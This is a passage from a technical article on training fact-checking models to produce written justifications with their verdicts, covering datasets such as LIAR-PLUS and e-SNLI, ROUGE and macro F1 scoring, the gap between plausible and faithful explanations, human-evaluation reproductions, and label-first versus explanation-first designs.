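# Free-text explanations for model predictions: training a model to summarise evidence as the justification for its verdict

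## What a written justification for a verdict is

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true based on evidence. Many systems output only a label, the verdict. Since about 2020, researchers have also trained models to produce a few sentences with the label, usually a summary of the evidence, and have presented them as the reason for the verdict. Such a passage is a free-text explanation, which gives a reason for a model's prediction in ordinary sentences rather than numerical scores or highlighted words. Much of the training text comes from professional fact-checkers, who have published thousands of verdicts with written justifications. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first model that picks out explanatory sentences from a fact-check and predicts the verdict at the same time. An example from the paper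 shows such a model's input and intended output.

### A claim about oil spills

In June 2010, while oil from the Deepwater Horizon rig was still leaking into the Gulf of Mexico, Eric Johnson, a Republican candidate for governor of Georgia, argued on his blog for more offshore drilling. He wrote that the last major American oil spill from a drilling accident had happened in 1969. Ten days later, Mariano (2010) checked the claim for PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, in *Johnson says last major drilling spill was in 1969*.

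Most of the article sets out evidence. According to a report by the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, the Santa Barbara spill of 1969 released an estimated 100,000 barrels and ranked seventh among the world's largest marine blowouts. Two other American blowouts, both in 1970, ranked eighth and tenth. Six more happened after 1990 and spilled nearly 13,700 barrels in total. Three scientists told Mariano that the volume of a spill has little to do with the damage, and one cited a Massachusetts spill of roughly 4,500 barrels that was still hurting wildlife four decades later. The article closes with a few sentences of judgment. The country's largest blowout did happen in 1969, but two of the world's largest happened in American waters the following year and far smaller spills have been devastating, so it makes no scientific sense to call 1969 the last "major" one.

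Johnson's sentence is the claim. The long middle of the article is the evidence, which researchers working with PolitiFact's texts call the ruling comments. The closing sentences are the justification, and the rating is the verdict, which many papers call "veracity". A model like the one Atanasova and colleagues built receives the claim and the ruling comments and has to produce the justification and the verdict.

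Atanasova and colleagues print the verdict in this case as Half-True, but PolitiFact rated the claim False. Mariano's article ends with that rating, and Holan (2010), in *Fact-checking the oil spill*, repeated it in the site's weekly round-up. The mix-up may come from the next sentence of Johnson's blog post, about tanker spills, which Mariano (2010), in *Candidate*, rated Half True a week later. The error is hard to catch from the justification alone, because one point is conceded and the rest rejected, and the text reads about as well under either rating.

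The justification also omits a relevant detail from the evidence. Johnson's claim was about drilling accidents, but the Massachusetts spill came from a ship that ran aground, and another scientist's example, in Panama, came from a broken storage container. The closing sentences reduce these cases to a general remark that smaller spills can be devastating, so a reader who sees only the justification can't tell that neither was a drilling accident.

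### Sentences instead of highlighted words

A common alternative is to highlight the input words that counted most towards a prediction. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) shows where this falls short with an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The first sentence describes a child laughing in a swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The right label is "neutral" because the child need not be the woman's daughter and the woman need not be a mother. Highlighting can pick out "mother" and "daughter", but neither sentence states this reason, so somebody has to write it down. Similarly, in the oil-spill case, highlighting "both in 1970" would leave the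 reader to work out why the date matters.

A free-text justification can be an extractive summary, which copies whole sentences from the source, or an abstractive summary, which is newly worded. Atanasova and colleagues' model produces extractive summaries. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, chose the abstractive form because they expected it to be more useful than sentences copied from a technical article for readers who know little about medicine.

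The usual argument for giving a written reason is that it helps the reader. Brand, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *E-BART*, point out that people may not accept a verdict before they understand the facts behind it, and that readers of PolitiFact already expect an explanation with each rating. Russo (2026), in *Through Smoke and Mirrors of the Post-Truth Era*, adds that well-grounded explanations of why a claim is false change beliefs more durably than a bare label. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, preferred ordinary sentences to formal logic partly because people can write them without training, and because existing text might one day supply them in bulk. But while highlighting can only mark words already in the text, generated explanations can contain hallucinations, statements with no basis in the evidence, as Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) warn in *Evaluating Evidence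 Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*.

### The parts of a model, and two scores

Cekinel and Karagoz (2024), in *Explaining Veracity Predictions with Evidence Summarization*, feed the claim and the evidence into an encoder, a stack of layers that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). A decoder writes the summary from those vectors, piece by piece. A head, here two small layers, turns the same vectors into scores for the possible verdicts. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the vector that a hidden layer computes for a given input is its activation.

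Training adjusts the model so as to lower a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual choice for the verdict is cross-entropy: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that gave the correct label 50% has a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave it 90% has a loss of about 0.11. The loss for the summary works the same way, word by word, against a reference text that already exists. Joint training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

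$$L = w_s L_{\text{summary}} + w_c L_{\text{verdict}}$$

The weights $w_s$ and $w_c$ set how much each task counts. The first term rewards text similar to the reference, and the second rewards the correct label. Neither term compares the summary with whatever led the model to its verdict.

Researchers mostly score the summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Suppose the reference is "the claim is not correct" and a model writes "the claim is correct". All four of the model's words are in the reference, and they cover four of its five words, so the ROUGE-1 score (the harmonic mean of those two fractions) is 0.89 out of 1. The ROUGE-2 score is 0.57, which is still high for a summary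 that reverses the meaning.

The common score for verdicts is macro F1. The F1 of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are right) and its recall (the share of that class's cases that the model identifies). Macro F1 averages F1 over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. With four labels, a model that gets every "unproven" claim wrong cannot score above 0.75, however few such claims there are.

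### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave this distinction the form that much later work uses. One of their examples is a text generator that learns from explanations written by humans. They expect its explanations to be plausible above all, with no guarantee that they are faithful.

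An explanation can be true and convincing without describing what caused the prediction. Camburu and colleagues report an earlier finding that, on the inference task described above, a model that sees only the second sentence of each pair still picks the right label 67% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among the three labels. It can do this because certain words tend to appear with certain labels. "Sleeping", for instance, appears mostly in contradictions. Suppose a model has learned this shortcut and is given the pair "A man plays guitar on stage" and "A man is sleeping". It predicts a contradiction because of the word "sleeping", and its decoder writes that nobody can play guitar on stage while asleep. The explanation is true and most readers would accept it, but the guitar had nothing to do with the prediction. The model would still predict a contradiction if the first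 sentence were "A man lies in bed with his eyes shut".

Camburu and colleagues trained a model to write explanations from the second sentence alone. By their grading, only about 7 of its first 100 explanations were correct, although the same kind of encoder got 66 of those 100 labels right. Shortcuts are evidently a poor basis for writing a correct explanation. The worry still applies to the guitar case, though, because a model that produces both outputs also receives the first sentence, so the head can rely on the shortcut while the decoder uses the full text.

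Whether the gap matters depends on how people use the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive reason, and assumes the model used that reason. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. They also warn against treating usefulness as a sign of faithfulness. In another invented example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could tell from the highlights which answers to trust, but the highlights don't show how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies what it explains. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models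 and on which inputs, instead of simply passing or failing it.

### Four datasets and who wrote them

What a model learns to write depends on the reference texts, and the authors of those texts had rather different jobs to do.

| Dataset | Size | Labels | Who wrote the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | about 570,000 sentence pairs | entailment, neutral, contradiction | crowdworkers |
| LIAR-PLUS | 12,836 claims | six, from true to pants-on-fire | PolitiFact journalists |
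| PUBHEALTH | 11,832 claims | true, false, mixture, unproven | journalists at fact-checking and news sites |
| e-FEVER | 67,687 claims | supports, refutes, not enough info | GPT-3, a language model |

e-SNLI is not about fact-checking, but the form of the task is the same, with a pair of texts, a label and a reason. Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and showed them each pair together with its correct label. The workers first highlighted the words that they thought essential and then wrote an explanation using at least half of them. The researchers filtered out formulaic answers (such as "just because", followed by the whole first sentence) and had workers redo these, 11% of the total. In a sample of 1,000 that the researchers graded by hand, the error rate was still just under 10%, and about twice that for entailment, where workers often gave only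 part of the reason.

The oil-spill example comes from LIAR-PLUS. Wang's *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (2017) collected about 12,800 short statements from PolitiFact with their ratings, and Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan (2018) added the justifications. Their program takes the section headed "Our Ruling" or, if there is none, the last five sentences of the article, and then deletes any sentence that contains the verdict or a word related to it. For Mariano's article, it takes the last five sentences, drops the one that announces the rating, and leaves the four that Atanasova and colleagues print. One of the four still says that the claim is "not factually correct". This is label leakage, in which text that should only be evidence or explanation gives away the answer. The justifications average 89 words, compared with 904 for the ruling comments.

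For PUBHEALTH, Kotonya and Toni gathered health claims from five fact-checking sites, a site that reviews health journalism, and the news agencies Associated Press and Reuters. They reduced 141 different ratings to four labels. The agencies do not rate their own headlines, so Kotonya and Toni assumed the headlines were true and used the news summaries as explanations. This affects 4,103 claims, which make up more than a third of the dataset and about two thirds of all claims labelled "true". For the headline "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths", for example, the explanation recounts how a man who said he had lost his wife and son to a tainted drug spoke to lawmakers. A journalist wrote it as news, not to justify a verdict. Only 348 claims are labelled "unproven", so macro F1 on this dataset depends heavily on a very small class.

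e-FEVER has no human explanations at all. It builds on FEVER, a set of 185,445 claims that annotators made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Brand and colleagues describe how its makers, Stammbach and Ash, added the rest: one system retrieved evidence and predicted a verdict, and GPT-3, after seeing a few examples, summarised the evidence with respect to the claim. Where GPT-3 judged the evidence insufficient, it returned a stock "null" explanation, which happened for 9,298 of the 50,000 training claims. (Accounts of the labels differ. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) has "not enough info" folded into the other two, while Brand and colleagues and Cekinel and Karagoz both report results for all three.) A model with a high ROUGE score on e-FEVER has learned to write like GPT-3.

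### What the reference texts describe

None of these texts describes the reasoning of the model trained on it. Mariano explained in 2010 why a journalist rejected Johnson's claim, ten years before Atanasova and colleagues trained a model on the article. The crowdworkers explained labels that somebody else had chosen. GPT-3's summaries come closest, because a model wrote them, but a separate system predicted the verdict. If two models were trained on LIAR-PLUS, one that predicts the verdict from the evidence and one that predicts it from the wording of the claim, both would have the same four sentences as their target for the oil-spill case.

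More careful writers would not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot write reference texts for judging faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to write them would not need an explanation.

Researchers who train one model to produce both the verdict and the explanation argue that the architecture, rather than the data, links the two. Brand and colleagues argue that a system with separate models for verdict and explanation does not describe its own decisions, and that text from a joint model reflects them more closely. Cekinel and Karagoz go further and say that a generated summary can count as an explanation of the model's reasoning. Sharing an encoder makes a connection possible, but Wiegreffe and colleagues note that a large model could learn to label well and imitate human explanations well without relying on shared information for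 the two. They quote a warning by Narang and colleagues, who had built a model of this type, that it might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treat the connection between label and explanation as something to measure in each model.

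## Choosing evidence sentences and predicting the verdict together

The joint model that Atanasova and colleagues trained on LIAR-PLUS explains its verdict by copying four sentences from the ruling comments, which it chooses by making a yes-or-no decision about each sentence. Copying prevents the model from inventing facts, which is a risk with generated text, but the copied sentences may still have little to do with how it reached its verdict. For comparison, they also trained two separate models, one that only selects sentences and one that only predicts verdicts.

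### Labelling the sentences

Journalists write their justifications in their own words, so nothing in an article marks the sentences that support the rating. Atanasova and colleagues labelled these sentences automatically. For each claim, a program greedily picked the four sentences in the ruling comments that had the highest ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) with the journalist's justification. Four is the average number of sentences in a justification. A greedy program chooses sentences one at a time, which takes much less computation than trying every combination, since an average article has 39 sentences and so 82,251 possible sets of four. The selected sentences, called oracles, are labelled 1 and all the others 0.

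One claim in the data is that the Milwaukee County bus system has "among the highest fares in the nation". The journalist's justification was that some cities charge up to $4, compared with Milwaukee's $2.25, and that regular riders with a smart card pay only $1.75. The oracle sentences are arguably more informative, since they give the $1.75 fare, add that nine cities on the list charged more than $2.25, and name Nashville as the city that charges $4.

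The remaining oracle sentence only repeats the claim. It was selected because the journalist's justification also opens by repeating the claim, so the two sentences share many word pairs. Four of the six justifications that Atanasova and colleagues print restate the claim closely. A model trained on these labels therefore learns to pick some sentences that explain nothing.

### One encoder, two outputs

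The encoder is DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. It accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, while the ruling comments average 904 words. Atanasova and colleagues therefore split the text into windows of 300 tokens that overlap by 60 tokens, and average the two sets of vectors for the tokens in each overlap. They cap the total length at 1,200 tokens, or five windows, so the longest articles presumably lose their endings.

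The vector for each token depends on all the other tokens in its window. Information passes between windows only through the averaging in the overlaps. Atanasova and colleagues do not say whether every window repeats the claim. If only the first window contains it, the encoder processes most of the evidence without the claim.

The program places a special marker before the claim and before each sentence, and the vector at a marker represents the text that follows it. Small layers on top turn these vectors into a number $z_i$ for each sentence and a number $u_c$ for each of the six verdicts. A sigmoid function converts the sentence numbers into probabilities, and a softmax function does the same for the verdicts:

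$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}} \qquad\qquad q_c = \frac{e^{u_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} e^{u_k}}$$

The six verdict probabilities add up to 1, so a higher probability for "false" leaves less for the other labels. The 39 sentence probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so all of them could be high or low. After training, the model outputs the four sentences with the highest $p_i$ and the verdict with the highest $q_c$. It has no rule against picking two sentences that make the same point.

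Between the encoder and these outputs, the joint model has cross-stitch layers, a design from computer vision that lets two tasks borrow each other's features. Each task has two sets of 100 features, one intended for that task alone and one for what the tasks have in common. With $E$ for the explanation and $F$ for the fact-check, the layer mixes a set of features from each side:

$$\tilde h_E = \alpha_{EE}\,h_E + \alpha_{EF}\,h_F \qquad\qquad \tilde h_F = \alpha_{FE}\,h_E + \alpha_{FF}\,h_F$$

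If $\alpha_{EE}$ were 0.9 and $\alpha_{EF}$ were 0.1, the explanation task would mix its own features with the verdict task's in a ratio of nine to one. If $\alpha_{EF}$ and $\alpha_{FE}$ were both zero, the tasks would share only the encoder. Training sets these weights, along with a second group, $\beta$, that combines each task's two mixed sets of features into a single vector.

The learned values of $\alpha$ would give some idea of how closely the two tasks depend on each other, but Atanasova and colleagues do not report them. Even a large $\alpha_{EF}$ would be weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, because the model can select four sentences as its explanation and still base its verdict on a fifth, or on the wording of the claim.

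### Why the weights are 0.9 and 0.1

The joint loss is the weighted sum from the previous section, with a weight of 0.9 for the sentence labels and 0.1 for the verdict. A rough calculation suggests that the explanation does not count nine times as much as the verdict, despite these weights.

Take a model that has learned nothing about individual claims. It gives each of the six verdicts a probability of 1/6, for a loss of $\ln 6$, or about 1.79. For the sentences, the best it can do is to give each one the base rate of 4 in 39. The average loss per sentence is then

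$$-\tfrac{4}{39}\ln\tfrac{4}{39}-\tfrac{35}{39}\ln\tfrac{35}{39}\approx 0.33$$

With equal weights, the verdict loss would contribute more than five times as much to the total as the sentence loss. The chosen weights make the contributions about 0.18 for the verdict and 0.30 for the sentences. Atanasova and colleagues found these weights by trying different values, and report that the best ones brought the two losses to roughly the same scale.

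### Small changes in both scores

Atanasova and colleagues tested the models on 1,255 claims. ROUGE scores here are out of 100, and a dash means the score does not apply.

| System | Verdict macro F1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's model, from data about the claim such as its speaker | 0.274 | – | – |
| First four sentences of the article | – | 6.96 | 24.38 |
| Oracle sentences | 0.300 | 22.23 | 39.26 |
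| Separate models | 0.313 | 13.51 | 31.58 |
| Joint model | 0.323 | 12.90 | 30.93 |

All the verdict scores are low. Guessing at random among six labels would give at most about 0.17, and the same kind of verdict model scores only 0.443 even when given the journalist's justification. The jointly trained model scores 0.010 higher than the separate model. If these were plain accuracies, that gain would be 12 or 13 more correct verdicts out of 1,255, and the sampling error of each score alone would be about 0.013. Atanasova and colleagues report neither confidence intervals nor repeated training runs, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

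After joint training, the selected sentences overlap slightly less with the journalists' justifications, the opposite of what Atanasova and colleagues had expected. They suggest that the oracle sentences partly differ from the sentences needed for the verdict, so a model trained on both tasks selects fewer oracle sentences and more of the evidence that matters for the verdict. In support, they note that a verdict model trained on the oracle sentences alone scores 0.300, compared with 0.313 for a model that receives the whole article, though this gap is also small. Alternatively, the verdict task may take up capacity that sentence selection needed.

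Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein (2021) provide better evidence for the mismatch in *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing*. They trained a different model, Longformer, to predict verdicts only, then used its gradients to find the six sentences in each article that most influenced the verdict. Gradients measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes in each input word. The selected sentences had a ROUGE-L of 25.86 with the journalists' justifications, compared with 25.84 for the first six sentences of the article and 30.58 for six sentences chosen by a model trained on the oracles. By this measure, the most influential sentences were about as similar to a journalist's justification as the article's opening was. Jolly and colleagues warn that gradient-based selection can be noisy, and ROUGE misses paraphrases. Still, the result casts doubt on the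 assumption that a model relies on the same sentences a journalist would cite.

A low ROUGE score can also reflect a bad reference text. The Florida politician Marco Rubio claimed that more than half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The "justification" for this claim in LIAR-PLUS is a question about how Rubio's numbers had fared, followed by a restatement of what he said. The separate model picked sentences that mostly repeat Rubio's statement. The joint model got the lower ROUGE score even though it included the relevant figure of 699,924 cancelled trial modifications, which is slightly more than half. Atanasova and colleagues chose this example, so it cannot show how often this happens.

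### What human readers preferred

Atanasova and colleagues asked three annotators to compare explanations for 40 test claims. For each claim, the annotators saw the journalist's justification, the separate model's sentences and the joint model's sentences in random order. They ranked the three texts from 1 (best) to 3, with ties allowed, on coverage (whether the text includes every important point), non-redundancy, non-contradiction and overall quality. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict.

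| Criterion | Journalist | Separate | Joint | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 | 0.26 |
| Non-redundancy | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 0.18 |
| Non-contradiction | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.48 | −0.10 |
| Overall | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.90 | 0.32 |

The joint model did better on coverage and overall, and slightly worse on the other two criteria. Annotator agreement was poor throughout, below the minimum alpha of 0.67 that researchers usually look for. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the ranking task may be too hard for people, and that annotators differ in how readily they declare a tie. The individual scores fit the second explanation. Without ties, an annotator's three average ranks would add up to 6. For coverage, the third annotator's add up to 3.97, so this person must have given most texts a shared first place.

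All three annotators preferred the joint model on coverage, by 0.21, 0.32 and 0.08 of a rank. The overall result is less certain, because two annotators preferred the joint model but the third preferred the separate one (1.76 against 1.82). If each annotator ranked all 40 claims, the joint model's average overall lead of 0.13 amounts to about 16 rank positions over 120 rankings.

In another test, annotators saw a claim and a single explanation and decided whether the claim was true or false, or said that the explanation did not give enough information. Two people judged each text.

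| Outcome | Journalist | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gave the right verdict | 40.3% | 23.7% | 30.0% |
| Both gave the wrong verdict | 6.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Both found the text insufficient | 6.5% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| They disagreed | 46.8% | 40.0% | 42.5% |

The percentages for the two models fit whole numbers of texts out of 80, with both annotators right on 24 of the joint model's texts and 19 of the separate model's. This difference of 6.3 percentage points is well within what chance produces in samples of this size, since its standard error is about 7 points if the two sets of texts are treated as independent samples. When the annotators had to choose among all six PolitiFact ratings, both were right on 16.3% of the joint model's texts and 13.8% of the separate model's, a difference of two texts.

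The gap between the journalists' justifications and either model's is larger, but even the journalists' led both readers to the right answer less than half the time. This is probably partly because the readers had to choose between true and false, and a claim that PolitiFact calls half-true doesn't clearly fit either.

In this test, a reader's answer counts as right if it matches PolitiFact's verdict. The joint model's macro F1 is 0.323, so its own verdict must often have differed from PolitiFact's. In those cases, readers who answered correctly had inferred a different verdict from the one the explanation was supposed to explain. The test therefore measures how well four sentences convey the journalist's conclusion. Atanasova and colleagues do not report how the readers' answers compared with the model's predictions, although this would have been easy to check.

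### Repeating the coverage test

The ranking experiment later became part of ReproHum, a project in which different laboratories repeat human evaluations from published work on language technology. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated the coverage test with the same 40 claims and the same texts. Their annotators were three doctoral students with experience in fact-checking or related tasks, whereas the original annotators were colleagues of the original researchers.

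The students gave the journalists' justifications an average rank of 1.58, the joint model's 1.83 and the separate model's 2.03. The joint model's lead over the separate model was 0.20, close to the 0.21 in the original study. All three students ranked the joint model ahead of the separate one, although for one student the lead was only 0.03. Another student ranked the joint model's justifications above the journalists'. Agreement was 0.35, a little higher than before. Loakman and Lin conclude that the result supports the original finding on coverage, but caution that the pattern may not hold for the other criteria.

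A second team, Gao and colleagues (2024), ran the same test and got a result that appeared to contradict the original. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) report a correlation of −0.54 between the average ranks from this repeat and the original ones. To decide between this repeat and Loakman and Lin's, they gave the annotators' instructions to three panels of three language models each. The panels' scores were much more like those of the original annotators and of Loakman and Lin than those of Gao and colleagues, and Huidrom and Belz consider it far more likely that Gao and colleagues' result is the misleading one.

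| Who ranked the texts for coverage | Journalist | Separate | Joint | Joint model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original annotators (recalculated) | 1.46 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 0.17 |
| Loakman and Lin | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.83 | 0.20 |
| Gao and colleagues | 2.18 | 1.93 | 1.63 | 0.30 |
| Small language models | 1.83 | 2.08 | 2.02 | 0.06 |
| Large language models | 1.78 | 2.14 | 1.89 | 0.25 |
| Language models of mixed size | 1.83 | 1.97 | 1.84 | 0.13 |

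The panels disagree about the journalists' justifications, which Gao and colleagues' annotators ranked last. Each panel has only three averages, so that one reversal is enough to turn the correlation negative. Atanasova and colleagues ran the experiment to test whether joint training improves coverage, and every panel put the joint model ahead on that measure. Gao and colleagues found the largest lead.

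The first row of the table also indicates how much precision to expect. The original scoring program is not available, so Huidrom and Belz wrote their own, and from the original annotators' raw rankings they got a lead of 0.17 instead of 0.21. Results vary even more between human panels. In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) list 18 evaluations that two teams have repeated, and this one ranks 15th for consistency of scores. They observe that evaluations with more annotators tend to be more reproducible, and every human panel here had only three annotators.

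The joint model's sentences do seem to cover more of the important points for these 40 claims, by about a fifth of a rank. It is less certain that joint training caused the difference, because all the panels judged output from the same two trained models, and training a neural network again with different random starting values can give noticeably different results. Training each model several times could settle this in a way that adding annotators cannot. Neither ReproHum team repeated the overall ranking or the test in which readers guessed the verdict, so those results still come only from the original annotators.

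### Editing the extracted sentences

Sentences taken from different parts of an article often read badly together. In one example from Atanasova and colleagues, about a campaign that paid workers in gift cards, an oracle sentence reports that "neither Conston nor Burgess" gave a number, and the reader can't tell who they are. One remedy is to train a decoder that writes new text, but this takes a lot of data and computing power. Jolly and colleagues instead edit the extracted sentences with existing language models. They call the method unsupervised because it needs no examples of rough explanations paired with polished ones.

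The procedure starts from six extracted sentences for LIAR-PLUS or five for PUBHEALTH and makes 220 attempts to improve them. At each attempt, the program picks a phrase at random and tries one of these edits:

- It inserts a word before the phrase, which the language model RoBERTa supplies from the context.
- It deletes the phrase.
- It swaps the phrase with others and keeps the version that GPT-2, another language model, rates as most fluent.

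The program then computes a score for the new text:

$$f = f_{\text{fluency}}^{1.5}\cdot f_{\text{meaning}}\cdot f_{\text{length}}^{1.4}\cdot f_{\text{names}}^{0.95}$$

Fluency is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to the whole text. Meaning is the similarity between the new text and the extracted sentences, measured for both keywords and the whole text. The length factor is higher for shorter texts, and the last factor counts the names of people, places and organisations. The program keeps an edit if the new score divided by the old one exceeds 1.10 for insertions, 0.97 for deletions or 0.94 for swaps. It can therefore keep a deletion that lowers the score by 2%, but an insertion has to raise the score by more than 10%. Afterwards a grammar checker corrects the text, the program removes sentences without a verb, and Pegasus, a summarisation model, paraphrases what is left.

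The edited texts are easier to read. On the Flesch scale, where higher is easier and 60 to 70 counts as plain English, the LIAR-PLUS explanations rose from 58.8 to 66.3 and the PUBHEALTH ones from 48.6 to 61.4. The journalists' justifications score 58.8 and 49.3. Some of the improvement is expected, because the method tends to cut text and the Flesch formula gives shorter sentences higher scores. ROUGE-L fell slightly, from 30.58 to 30.08 on LIAR-PLUS and from 26.24 to 24.37 on PUBHEALTH.

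Two annotators for each dataset compared the edited and unedited versions of 40 explanations, and their preferences were mixed. On PUBHEALTH, both usually found the edited text more fluent and better overall. On LIAR-PLUS, one annotator found the edited text more fluent in 57.5% of cases, while the other preferred the unedited text in 77.5%. The last row of the results repeats the label "Fluency" but seems to give the overall preference, and there both LIAR-PLUS annotators preferred the unedited text. When they saw a difference in coverage, they nearly always favoured the unedited version.

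Editing the extracted sentences can remove important content. One PUBHEALTH claim says that the American health agency CDC might have to stop calling COVID-19 an epidemic because so few people were dying. The extracted sentences include the key rebuttal that deaths had fallen but were still at the epidemic threshold and would probably rise. The edited version keeps only the fall in deaths, which supports the claim. Another claim concerns a rumour that armed Muslim men had shot at hikers near Los Angeles. The extracted sentences say there was no evidence that the detained men had committed a crime. The edited version instead clears the campers and hikers, who had not been accused of anything.

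Jolly and colleagues present both cases as examples of editing that preserved the information needed for the fact-check, which is hard to accept. The scoring function does little to prevent such errors because it compares the new text with the old by general similarity, which barely changes when a few words are dropped or moved to another sentence, and it has no term for the claim or the verdict. The editing also happens after the model has made its prediction, so it can only weaken whatever connection the selected sentences had with that prediction.

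Jolly and colleagues also had annotators guess the verdict from an explanation. Each annotator read 30 unedited and 30 edited explanations. Across the two datasets, the guesses matched the original rating for 67 of 120 unedited explanations and 60 of 120 edited ones.

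## Writing a new summary and predicting the verdict together

Jolly and colleagues improved the wording of an explanation after the model had already made its prediction. A model with a decoder can write the explanation itself, and its designers then have to decide which output comes first and whether the other depends on it. Let $x$ stand for the claim and its evidence, $y$ for the verdict and $e$ for the explanation. The common designs differ in how they split up the probability of a verdict and an explanation occurring together:

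| Design | Probability of $y$ and $e$ given $x$ | Possible influence |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel heads | $p(y\mid x)\,p(e\mid x)$ | none between the two outputs |
| Label first | $p(y\mid x)\,p(e\mid x,y)$ | the verdict can shape the explanation |
| Explanation first | $p(e\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,e)$ | the explanation can shape the verdict |

Both ordered designs can express any relationship between $y$ and $e$. Parallel heads assume that, once the input is fixed, the verdict carries no further information about the explanation. Suppose the evidence is so mixed that a model gives "true" and "false" 50% each, and is equally likely to write a summary supporting either one. Outputs sampled from parallel heads will then contradict each other half the time. A label-first model with the same probabilities could match its explanation to its verdict every time, but this isn't guaranteed, because the decoder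 may not use the verdict it receives.

A model described as "joint" could have any of the designs in the table. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts systems into predict-then-explain, explain-then-predict and jointly-predict-and-explain, and defines the joint ones by a shared architecture, which every design in the table can have.

### Two orders on the same sentence pairs

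Camburu and colleagues compared the two orders on e-SNLI. In their label-first model, a single encoder turns the two sentences of a pair into separate vectors, $u$ and $v$. The model joins these with their absolute difference and elementwise product to form $[u, v, |u-v|, u\odot v]$, from which a small classifier predicts the label. A decoder receives the same features and writes the explanation, always starting with the label. That first word is the correct label during training and the classifier's prediction afterwards. The loss weights the label at 0.6 and the explanation at 0.4.

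The other order uses two separate networks. One writes an explanation $e$ from the sentence pair, and the other predicts the label from $e$ alone, which is stricter than the explanation-first row of the table. This works on e-SNLI because the explanations usually reveal the label. Given explanations written by people, the second network predicts 96.83% of labels correctly. But some explanations fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" explains both why "a woman is in the park" entails "a person is in the park" and why it contradicts "there is nobody in the park".

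| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | – |
| Label first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation first, simple decoder | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, decoder with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Writing the explanation first lowered accuracy by about two points, well above the 0.3 to 0.5 points by which repeated training runs varied. The gain in explanation quality is harder to attribute to the order. Camburu and colleagues chose the label-first model's settings for label accuracy, and the explanation-first models' settings for how well they predicted the words of human explanations. The label-first model also lacked attention, which lets the decoder look back at individual words of the input and which raised the explanation-first score from 49.8% to 64.27%. Without attention, the explanation-first model still led the label-first model by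 15 points, but Camburu and colleagues graded at most 100 explanations per model by hand, so that gap is only about two standard errors.

Camburu and colleagues conclude that when the explanation-first model gets a label right, one can be more confident that it did so for the right reasons. The explanation determines the label, because the second network has no other input. But the shortcuts may have moved into the first network. If the word "sleeping" prompts that network to write something that sounds like a contradiction, the label faithfully reflects the explanation but still depends on the shortcut.

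Wiegreffe and colleagues later repeated this kind of comparison with T5, a language model that treats every task as turning one text into another. They also used CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge with written explanations. For a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the explanation is that this "usually" indicates a good time. A network given only the explanation and the answer choices has to guess the question. Adding the question back raised accuracy by 5.6 points on one version of CoS-E and 12.2 on another, compared with 1.1 on e-SNLI, where Camburu and colleagues had told annotators to write self-contained explanations.

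The explanations were also less informative when the network that wrote them had never been trained on labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with a network that predicts answers from explanations. On the first version of CoS-E, its accuracy was 84.8% with human explanations, 62.0% with those from a joint label-first model, and 53.5% with those from an explanation-only network. On e-SNLI, it was 90.5% with the joint model's explanations and 89.1% with the explanation-only network's. They interpret this to mean that a network has to choose an answer, at least implicitly, before it can write a reason for it, and that it chooses badly without training on labels.

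### Label and explanation in one string

Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) removed the separate classifier in *WT5?!*. They put the word "explain" before the input and trained T5 to write the label, the word "explanation" and then the reason as one piece of text. For a film review, the target might be "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". T5 conditions each token on those before it, so this is a label-first model without any special architecture.

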